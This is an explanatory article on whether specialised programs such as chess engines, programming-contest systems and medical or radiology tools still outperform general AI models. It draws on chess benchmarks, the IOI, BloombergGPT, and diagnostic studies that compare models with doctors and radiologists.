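Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared the same people's results in ordinary chess tournaments and in freestyle events. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein's summary, the three researchers found no correspondence between the two sets of results. They concluded that centaurs need different skills from ordinary chess players, and suggested that these might include analysing data and configuring the engine.

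ZackS fits this pattern, but chess knowledge may still have helped. People chose whether to enter freestyle events, and weak players probably had more reason to enter if they were unusually good with computers. Among entrants, players with lower chess ratings might therefore have had more technical skill, which could hide any benefit from chess knowledge. Cramton and Stephen also knew more about chess than their ratings suggest, at least in the openings they had studied.

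Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to isolate one part of the centaur's job, deciding whose move to trust. They replaced the person and the engine with two neural networks. Maia imitates human players, in this case those rated about 1900, and Leela learned entirely by playing against itself. Neither searched ahead. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one with each colour from 500 opening positions.

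In the first experiment, Leela was about as strong as Maia. The managers included a stronger version of Stockfish, which evaluated the two proposed moves, and a network trained on the results of earlier games, which was given the board position but not the moves. Another manager, an "oracle", simulated the rest of the game using information about how the opponent would reply.

| Player or manager | Average score per game |
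|---|---:|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Expert engine with its shallowest search | 0.478 |
| Expert engine at its best | 0.501 |
| Trained network | 0.544 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

All of these managers achieved synergy, because their teams outscored Maia alone. Searching more deeply helped the expert engine very little. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it chose moves that would have worked if it had continued the game itself, but that Maia and Leela might not be able to follow up. The trained network had learned something about when each partner was likely to do better. For example, it took attacked pieces into account, so it had apparently learned some chess.

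The researchers then kept Maia the same and paired it with three progressively stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. Both the expert engine and the trained network still achieved synergy with the first version, but neither did with the two strongest. The oracle still made large gains, usually by choosing Maia only rarely. Maia could therefore still contribute, but the realistic managers could not identify when.

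No people took part in the simulation, and Maia matches human moves only a little over half the time. Leela without search is also far weaker than the engines centaurs normally use. A real centaur can explore a line, consult another engine or propose a third move, but the managers could do none of these. But the oracle's score exaggerates what a person could achieve, because no player knows the opponent's replies in advance. The expert engine's result is also discouraging for human referees, because at its deepest setting the engine would have scored 0.942 by playing its own moves, far more than the team scored when it chose between Maia's and Leela's.

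## How long do specialised programs stay ahead of general AI models?

Specialised programs have stayed ahead of general models for anywhere from decades to no time at all. Chess engines have outplayed language models for as long as language models have existed, and were still far ahead in late 2026. A version of OpenAI's o1 model tuned for programming contests kept its lead for a few months. The financial model BloombergGPT was probably behind GPT-4 on most tasks by the time Bloomberg announced it.

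### How an engine and a language model choose a move

A chess engine starts from an exact record of the board and searches by trying a legal move, every reply to it, every answer to each reply, and so on. At the end of each line, an evaluator estimates which side is better, usually in hundredths of a pawn. The engine works backwards from these estimates, assuming both players choose their best moves.

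A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead gives 30⁴ = 810,000 lines, and an engine has to skip most of them. If it has already found a move that keeps the game level, and then sees that the opponent could answer a second move by winning a rook, it can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, which could only make that move look worse. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets the engine search much deeper in the same time without changing its choice.

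Programmers wrote Deep Blue's evaluator by hand. Later engines use neural networks, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) describe in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives Stockfish an approximate Elo rating of at least 3,200 at its highest skill level.

A language model works from text and writes its answer a fragment at a time. Its training data includes many annotated games, so its openings are often good, but 30 moves later it may be working from the wrong position. Reasoning models can search a little by writing out an analysis before answering. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, contrasts Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions per second, with language models, which narrow the choice of moves by pattern recognition, much as people do.

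The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, isn't the main obstacle to playing chess well. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a transformer with only 270 million parameters that reached grandmaster level after its developers trained it to imitate Stockfish, though it could only play chess.

### Game Arena and the other tests of 2025

In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where general models play games against each other. Google conceded in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialised engines would beat all of them "without a doubt". Eight models played the opening chess knockout from text alone, without tools. OpenAI's o3 won every round 4–0, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*.

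The standard of play was low. In one game from the final, which the grandmaster Luke McShane annotated in *LLM chess* (2025), o3 lost its queen on move 12. Grok lost its own queen four moves later by allowing a knight to attack it and the king at once. McShane called the play woeful but a huge step forward from a couple of years earlier, and noted that most games at least ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that the organisers estimated o3's strength on a human scale at 1686 and Grok's at 1395. The main championship for engines requires an estimated rating of 3,000 to enter.

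Two research papers from the same year found even weaker play. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) let models request the current board and a list of legal moves before choosing. A model lost if it repeatedly gave invalid answers or used ten turns of conversation without moving. The models first played an opponent that picked its moves at random. Of the 44 models, only reasoning models scored above 50%, and the others lost an average of 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions. o3, on its low reasoning setting, had a rating of only 758 against a chess engine at reduced strength.

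Part of this weakness came from the interface. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and legal moves directly in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, o4-mini's score against the random player rose from 73% to 97%. Removing the list of legal moves from the original setup lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 62% to 37% but raised o4-mini's from 73% to 87%.

Liu and colleagues gave most of their 13 models a list of legal moves. Over more than 800 chess games, none of the models beat Maia-1100, a version of Maia, which imitates human play, that is roughly as strong as an average Lichess player. Some lost to a player that moved at random, mainly because they gave moves in the wrong format or chose illegal ones despite having the list.

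### How good are the newest models at chess?

Models improved quickly over the next few months. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models available in February 2026, with 40 games for each pair. The models were given the position and the moves so far, but no tools or list of legal moves. A model lost if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 316 points above o3, which had swept the knockout six months before. With that gap, o3 should score about 14% against Gemini 3 Pro.

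Illegal moves had become rare among the best models but not the rest. Gemini 3 Pro had to retry after an illegal move less than once every five games, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of them came in the first half of the game, probably because the models had memorised common openings. A typical mistake was to leave the king in check.

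The newest ratings come from ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which includes models released in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the language models with a rating of 2243, based on 13 games, with a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996 after 61 games, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867 after 11. ChessBench LLM calibrates its scale to human ratings using engines whose strength on Lichess is known.

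Fable's first attempt at a move was legal 98.2% of the time. If moves are independent, its chance of playing a 40-move game without trying an illegal move is 0.982⁴⁰, or about 48%. The chance is about 92% for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose first attempts were legal 99.8% of the time, and 100% for an engine.

The next table shows that the same model's ratings vary greatly between tests. One entry comes from another leaderboard, which Doroshenko (2026) lists in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

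| Model | Test | Rating |
|---|---|---:|
| o3 | Game Arena estimate, August 2025 | 1686 |
| o3 | ChessBench LLM | 1334 |
| o3, low effort | Kolasani and colleagues | 758 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | Bhaskar and colleagues | 2201 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | ChessBench LLM | 2178 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Leaderboard listed by Doroshenko | 1869 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | Bhaskar and colleagues | 2071 |
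| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | ChessBench LLM | 1587 |

The tests use different rating scales, opponents and prompts, so it's safer to measure progress within one test. On ChessBench LLM, the top rating among reasoning models rose by 844 points from o3 (April 2025) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon added only 65 points over the next nine months, well within the margin of error. These figures don't support any particular date for general models to catch up with chess engines.

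General progress also doesn't reliably make models better at chess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, has a rating of 1643 on the same leaderboard, about the same as the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill at one game doesn't always transfer to another either. Gemini 3 Pro led Game Arena's chess rankings but lost money at poker, which GPT-5.2 won.

The remaining gap is large even when the specialist can't search. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the neural network from the chess engine Leela by having it choose moves without looking ahead. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the network has a rating of 2987 on their scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 786 points lower, so it should score about one point in 100 games against the network.

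### Competitive programming: a lead of a few months

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming and a scaffold built for the contest. OpenAI described the results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

IOI problems consist of subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 attempts per problem. For each subtask, o1-ioi's scaffold generated 10,000 candidate programs, ran them on test inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the candidates and spread the 50 submissions across the subtasks. The system scored 213 points, placing it at the 49th percentile of contestants. OpenAI estimated that choosing submissions at random would have scored only 156, so the hand-built strategy added nearly 60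 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model without the special strategy. It scored 396 within the normal limit of 50 submissions, well above the gold threshold. OpenAI still generated about 1,000 answers per problem, but simply submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. For some problems, o3 also wrote a slow, simple program to check the output of its fast one, a step nobody had built in.

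The contest took place in September 2024 and OpenAI published o3's result the following February, so the specialised system's lead lasted five months at most. On Codeforces, o3 was also rated higher (2724) than o1-ioi with its strategy (2214), though Zheng and colleagues showed that such ratings can change a great deal with the choice of contests.

OpenAI trained o3 on many kinds of problem, including programming, where a computer can check the answers automatically. The general model had therefore received much of the specialist's training, so the comparison doesn't show that such training was useless. The comparison also came from one company, which tested o3 after the contest and gave it more training computation than o1-ioi. It shows that a better general model made a particular scaffold unnecessary, but not that a similar scaffold would have added nothing to o3.

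### BloombergGPT: a specialist that started behind

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial and the rest was general. It did better on financial tasks than the general models Bloomberg compared it with, such as GPT-NeoX and BLOOM. But the comparison did not include GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the announcement.

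In 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required several steps of arithmetic on company reports, while BloombergGPT answered 43%. GPT-4 was also slightly better at classifying news headlines. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations in financial documents, scoring about 61 to GPT-4's 57. Smaller models trained only for that task also beat GPT-4.

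This was an uneven test of specialised against general training. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much computation for GPT-4 as Bloomberg did for its model. A financial model of GPT-4's size might have beaten GPT-4. But a company deciding whether to build its own model has to compare it with the models the largest laboratories sell, and by that comparison BloombergGPT had lost its general lead before the announcement.

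### The bitter lesson

Many people would explain the last two cases with *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a field into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that can use far more computation overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that scale best. He takes his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

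The programming case fits this well. People designed o1-ioi's strategy for one contest, and more learning replaced it within months. BloombergGPT fits less well because Bloomberg did not write financial rules into it. It learned from text in much the same way as the general model, which had more computation and usually won despite having less specialised data.

Sutton's claim concerns general methods, not general models, so chess is not a counterexample. Stockfish is a narrow program, but it relies on search and learning. The claim held within computer chess when self-taught networks overtook handwritten evaluators. It doesn't imply that a model trained on the whole internet should beat a program that applies the same two methods to chess alone.

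Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments happen to include a small test of the lesson. They built Queen, a chess-playing language model that improves by analysing the positions after its candidate moves, combining the analyses and training on the result. They seeded one version with explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol and another with explanations generated from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation rules. The Stockfish version started 333 rating points ahead, but after three rounds of search and retraining its lead had shrunk to 151. This fits the pattern Sutton describes, but the evidence is only suggestive because each rating is based on 32 games.

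However, a program's strength depends on more than the computation it uses during play. An Anthropic researcher ran a modern chess program on a 1995 computer, which beat an older program on a present-day PC, according to GRYOnline.pl's *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena*. This doesn't refute Sutton, since developers can use large amounts of computation to improve a program before it reaches the old machine. But it does show that a good specialised program can keep the benefits of that work while needing very little computation to run.

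The lesson is weak as a forecast because it gives no dates, so a specialised program's lead today can't disprove it. A business that needs a program for the next three years may not care whether a general model overtakes it in ten.

### What protects a specialised program?

In these cases, exact search does the most to keep specialised programs ahead. It needs a clear definition of winning and rules that a computer can simulate perfectly with little computation. In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's written explanation of a position covered about 24 half-moves in total. Its hidden reasoning may have covered more, but almost certainly not the millions of positions that Stockfish evaluates each second. Few fields allow this kind of search. In medicine, for example, a program could try a million treatments on a simulated patient, but it couldn't count on the simulation being right.

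Special data keeps a program ahead only if the task depends on that data and rivals can't get something similar. BloombergGPT's data was only partly exclusive. By Bloomberg's count, documents the company wrote made up under 1% of the training text, and most of the financial material came from the web. The tasks on which GPT-4 did better also needed arithmetic and general reading skills, which more financial text would not necessarily improve.

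The input format can matter too. Leela's network represents each of the 64 squares separately, and Queen connects it directly to a small language model. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network from an early version of Queen and supplied the position as a written list of pieces, the rating fell from 1782 to 514. They gave 514 to any model that lost all 32 games, so it doesn't measure how weak the model was. Novaknown's headline applies the 514 to the finished Queen, which is rated 2697, but nobody tested that version without the network.

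Leela's network contains a great deal of chess knowledge, so this experiment removed that knowledge as well as a convenient format. In a cleaner comparison, Kolasani and colleagues replaced their usual board display with a standard one-line code for the position, which raised o4-mini's score from 73% to 95% but Grok 3 Mini's only from 62% to 63%. A bad format can therefore hide a model's ability, but a better one doesn't help every model. The same issue arises with radiology models, which work from scans rather than text.

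A specialised program may also stay ahead because nobody is trying very hard to replace it. Before the 2025 final, Elon Musk wrote that xAI had spent "almost no effort on chess", as the BBC reported in *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. Musk had a motive to play down the tournament, which his model then lost, but his claim is plausible because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve at programming and few to improve at chess. Liu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model from near the bottom of their table and, mostly by training it on chess, made it the best of the models that don't reason before answering. Larger companies could presumably do much more.

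A general model that matched a specialised program's skill would still not be a sensible replacement if it cost more. On ChessBench LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort cost about $4 per game, whereas Stockfish is free and runs on a phone.

### When the general model can call the specialist

All these contests separate the language model from the engine. In practice, a general model can often call a specialised program as a tool. For example, a language model could send a chess position to Stockfish and play the move it returns. If the model copies the position and the move correctly and never overrules the engine, the pair plays exactly as well as Stockfish, even if the model hasn't learned any chess. This is why Game Arena forbids tools.

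The language model can still make mistakes when it copies the position to the engine. If it copies the position correctly 99% of the time, it will get through 40 moves without an error in only about 67% of games (0.99⁴⁰). Using ordinary software to track the board and pass it to the engine removes this problem. Forecasting scaffolds similarly use separate programs for steps that the language model does less reliably.

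Queen reads the internal signals of Leela, the specialist network, instead of asking it for a move, then writes its own choice and an explanation. In positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela's first choice 54% of the time. Queen loses some of the specialist's skill, as its rating is 290 points below that of the Leela network it contains, so it should score about 16% against that network. *CHSM8* (2026) measured Queen at 2354 over 200 games on a different rating scale, so the claim that it plays like a grandmaster needs some caution.

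In return, Queen gives a reason for the move that comes from the same model that chose it. A language model that repeats Stockfish's move can write a fluent justification that has nothing to do with why the move is good. Queen has this problem too. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. It may have favoured its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues also accept that Queen sometimes describes tactics that aren't on the board.

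When a general model can use Stockfish as a tool, people may stop using Stockfish directly and ask the model about their games, while Stockfish still finds the moves. A specialised program becomes unnecessary only when the general model does as well without it at a similar cost. Until then, the general model has to identify which questions to pass to the specialised program. If it rates its own bad move highly, it may never call the engine.

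## Can doctors still diagnose better than AI?

By 2026, general models working from written records diagnosed at least as well as most of the doctors who competed with them, although the tests covered only a few branches of medicine. Radiologists still led on scans. In a test of 200 difficult cases, they solved only slightly more than the best model but were better at recognising the ones they couldn't solve.

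### Emergency cases on paper

The most realistic test of diagnosis from records used the files of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The test, reported in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), compared OpenAI's general model o1 with two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training). O1 and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages, using the text available so far: triage, when staff decide how urgently a new arrival needs care; the first assessment by an emergency doctor; and admission to a ward or intensive care.

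Two other doctors graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list scored 4 or 5, meaning it included the right diagnosis or something very close.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases, compared with 42 and 38 for the doctors. By admission, the first doctor had almost caught up, with 60 cases to o1's 62. With the extra information, that doctor got 18 more cases right and o1 got 11 more. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, so the result there counts as parity.

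One possible explanation is that broad knowledge of diseases matters most when there is little information and many diagnoses still fit. But this stage is also hard for models. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found that they were consistently weakest at listing possible diagnoses and stronger at naming the final one. The two findings are compatible, since early diagnosis can be hard for models and even harder for doctors.

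The two graders could rarely tell whether a person or a model had written a list. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. They gave the same quality score only 54% of the time, so the exact percentages based on those scores are less reliable than they look.

The records were the hospital's own notes rather than cases edited for teaching. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that the model works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The records were also private, so o1 is very unlikely to have been trained on them.

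The *Science* paper also compares an early version of o1 with hundreds of doctors, most of whom had answered the same questions for earlier studies. On a set of teaching cases, graders gave the model's written reasoning a perfect score 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for attending physicians. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for doctors using ordinary reference sources. It also scored about 20 points higher than doctors on six older diagnostic cases, but with so few cases the difference was not quite statistically significant.

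The preprint was called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), but the published title drops "superhuman". That change was sensible because the two people o1 beat in the emergency cases were both specialists in internal medicine. Emergency physicians deal with triage every day and might have done better at that stage, where o1's lead was clearest.

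### What the record leaves out

The two doctors never saw the patients. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman told Narang (2026) that in practice he examines people, looks at them, hears "the hesitation in their voices", phones other people and investigates. He thinks models are very good at combining information a doctor has already collected from different sources, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but not at the rest of the job.

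o1 didn't see the patients either. A nurse or doctor had to notice that someone was confused or short of breath and write it down before the model could use it. The experiment therefore compares how well people and a model interpret observations, not how well they make them. As with Meehl's broken leg, a doctor at the bedside may know something decisive that isn't in the record yet.

Some critics think this makes such comparisons worthless. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 critique, argues that text-only tests make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf", and that declaring the AI the winner is like saying calculators have replaced mathematicians. This is a good argument against concluding that o1 is a better doctor, but it goes too far as an objection to the experiment. Doctors sometimes give second opinions from a patient's file, and a test that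 uses only the file is appropriate for that task. The critique is also mainly about written summaries that other clinicians prepare for a test, and the emergency records were not prepared that way.

A more serious limitation is that naming the disease is often not the main decision in an emergency department. Staff have to decide who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. A doctor who sends someone with chest pain for the right urgent test has done well even if their first guess at the cause was wrong. Brodeur and colleagues came closer to measuring these decisions on 18 of the teaching cases, where they counted how many of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss appeared on each list. The early version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the doctors.

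The cases came from internal and emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to specialties that need other skills, such as making decisions about surgery. They also did not test psychiatry, paediatrics or obstetrics as separate fields.

Some evidence suggests that leading specialists kept an advantage for longer. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study, gave models and two doctors an examination in prenatal diagnosis. The models matched or beat both doctors on questions that mainly required recall, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. On cases that combined a patient's history, the stage of pregnancy and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the more senior doctor, a chief physician. However, one chief physician is a very small sample, and much better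 models than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were available by late 2026.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and doctors overall, but found that AI did worse than expert doctors. The reviewers judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. The review also averages results from old and new models, so it is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

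### Consultations with patients

A model that talks to patients has to choose its own questions, which makes the task harder than reading a file. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google and Beth Israel tested this with real patients between April and November 2025. They asked 100 people with appointments at a primary care clinic to chat by text beforehand with AMIE, a scaffold around Google's Gemini 2.5 models. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk, but never had to.

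Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the patients' records to establish each final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), and its first choice was correct in 55 (56%).

Blinded graders also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's staff, most of whom were doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in whether the plans were safe and appropriate, but the staff's plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. That may be because the staff had local knowledge, such as which tests the clinic can easily arrange, or because they had examined the patient.

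This is a fairer test of everyday medicine than the emergency records, but it's still an imperfect comparison. The clinic received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, and staff reported being unable to read them in only 16 of the 60 surveys they completed. AMIE was therefore often compared with a doctor who had access to its suggestions. AMIE's score may also be too high, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested largely on the judgment of clinicians who might have seen those suggestions. The patients also had a single main complaint, and the study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health problems.

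Researchers have compared newer models with doctors only in simulations. In September 2026, Nkansah and colleagues published a comparison of eight doctors with four general models and Doctorina, a medical scaffold. Each contestant questioned simulated patients in Polish, and the 150 cases were synthetic. The first column of results shows how often the contestant's main diagnosis matched the reference answer. The second also includes matches with reasonable alternatives the case writers listed.

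| Contestant | Reference diagnosis | Reference or listed alternative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% |

Every general model beat the doctors on the strict measure, but the doctors beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the generous one. The doctors seem to have often put a reasonable alternative first. With a real patient, a biopsy or the course of the illness might eventually show which diagnosis was right, but in a synthetic case the right answer is whatever the writers chose.

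The answer key doesn't fully explain the doctors' weaker results. Graders also rated the plans for tests and first treatment, and on average the doctors' plans scored below those of every AI system. They rated about a quarter of the doctors' treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with about 5% of Claude Opus 5's. However, the graders reviewed the general models separately from the doctors and Doctorina, so comparisons between the two groups are less exact.

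Doctorina, the specialised scaffold, led Kimi K3, the best general model, by only 3.3 points on the strict measure (95% interval −4.0 to 10.0), so the two performed about equally. Doctorina's developers ran the study and had an obvious interest in the comparison with doctors. The strong results of the four general models, which other companies built, are therefore more persuasive than Doctorina's own.

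Microsoft has reported an even larger lead. Its system MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as generalists on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). MAI-DxO is a scaffold that simulates a panel of medical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that the study was peer-reviewed but took place under controlled simulation conditions. Generalists would also often refer difficult cases to specialists, so the result does not show that MAI-DxO would beat the doctors who normally handle such cases.

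### Radiology's Last Exam

Images were much harder for general models. In September 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues published *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a test of 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions contributed cases, and two experienced radiologists chose difficult ones with a single clear diagnosis. Contestants had to name that diagnosis and got half a point for a partly correct answer.

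Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% diagnostic accuracy, and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. Datta and colleagues chose the cases to separate experts from novices, so the test shows that radiologists had a large advantage on hard cases, but it doesn't measure their advantage on routine scans.

Trainees seemed to lose their lead over AI quickly. On 20 November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51% on the same cases. That was 21 points more than GPT-5 had scored about three months earlier, but still 32 points behind the radiologists.

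However, the trainees' overall score of 45% is inconsistent with the original paper's breakdown by type of scan, which gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, those scores average about 56%, which would put the trainees ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The same calculation gives radiologists about 87% instead of 83%, while GPT-5's overall score matches its breakdown. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer to say that Gemini 3 Pro was roughly level with trainees. Radiologists have a large lead with either set of figures.

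### Why it pays to say "I don't know"

The second version of the exam, released in 2026, has 200 cases and tests whether contestants recognize when a case is beyond their ability. They rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

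The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case if all cases count equally. Suppose a reader sees a shadow on a CT scan and thinks there is a 40% chance that it is a particular rare tumour. Naming the tumour with full confidence has an expected score of

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2.

A correct answer scores 10, a wrong one loses 10, and admitting ignorance scores 0. With a 70% chance of being right, the reader's expected score for answering is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so answering is the better choice. The break-even point is 50%, below which it is better to admit ignorance.

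Over a whole exam, this can give equally knowledgeable readers different scores. For example, two readers might each diagnose 100 of the 200 cases correctly, always answering with full confidence. If the first also answered the other 100 and got them all wrong, their total would be 0. If the second said "I don't know" to 60 of them and got 40 wrong, their total would be 1,000 − 400 = 600.

In the test, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7, while Claude Fable 5, the best of the 16 models, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and almost matched the radiologists, so most of the human advantage on the main score seems to have come from avoiding confident mistakes. Claude Fable 5 would have overcome the gap of about 231 points if it had replaced just 24 fully confident errors with "I don't know".

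If penalties also match rewards at the lower confidence levels, a reader who is 60% sure gets the highest expected score by claiming full confidence. Under the Brier score, the same reader would do best by reporting 60%. The exam therefore mainly tests whether readers can tell when they are more likely to be wrong than right, which is still useful in a hospital, where a doubtful scan can go to a colleague.

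Developers can also train models to recognise which cases to pass to a person. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best model at this, and The Decoder reports that Meta had recently cut the model's rate of made-up answers nearly in half, because it now refuses more questions. Other developers could presumably do the same, so the radiologists' lead on the main score may not last long, especially as newer models were already available by November 2026.

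The two versions of the exam used different cases, so the difference between their results is not a reliable measure of progress. But the accuracy gap between radiologists and the best model was 53 points in the first version and had almost disappeared in the second. Much of that change is probably real, even if the newer cases happened to suit the models better.

### Choosing the picture and looking at it

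Diagnosing from a selected image skips part of a radiologist's work. A CT or MRI study can contain hundreds of slices, and the radiologist first has to find the few that matter. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues, measured how much this selection helps ten older models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' scores rose by 20% to 139% when they received images selected by a radiologist in addition to the patient's history. In another test, on 360 routine hospital cases, the models received full scans as video instead of the selected images. All eight models that could handle the most detailed video scored 5% to 31% lower than they had with the selected images.

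The models did better on single images than on full scans because an expert had already done part of the work by choosing the images. Newer models may handle full scans better, but a high score on single images does not show that a model could do the whole job without a radiologist.

A model can even get the right answer without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by asking eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a particular finding was present, then changing the image while keeping the question the same. If a model uses the image and correctly says that a patient has fluid around the lungs, it should change its answer to no when the X-ray is replaced with one of someone without fluid.

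The medical model LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question it answered. Mistral Small 4 sometimes changed its answer after the X-ray was swapped, but it did so about as often when the new X-ray showed the same thing as when it showed the opposite. Four systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers after the swap made those answers wrong.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a medical language model that could not see images. It scored 55.3% overall, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4, which both received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on a subset of questions where every finding was present, but always answering yes would have scored 100% on that subset.

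Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. The radiologists clearly did better, but only against models whose weights anyone can download; the strongest commercial models were not tested. More generally, a model's accuracy can look respectable on questions it could have answered without the image.

The most accurate system on the questions about findings was also the simplest. It combined image features from an X-ray network with a basic statistical classifier for each finding, and it could not read the question. Its average accuracy across the two groups of scans, those with the finding and those without, was 68.5%, higher than any language model's. Evidently, a specialised program can still beat language models on a narrow visual task.

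### When does a specialised medical model win?

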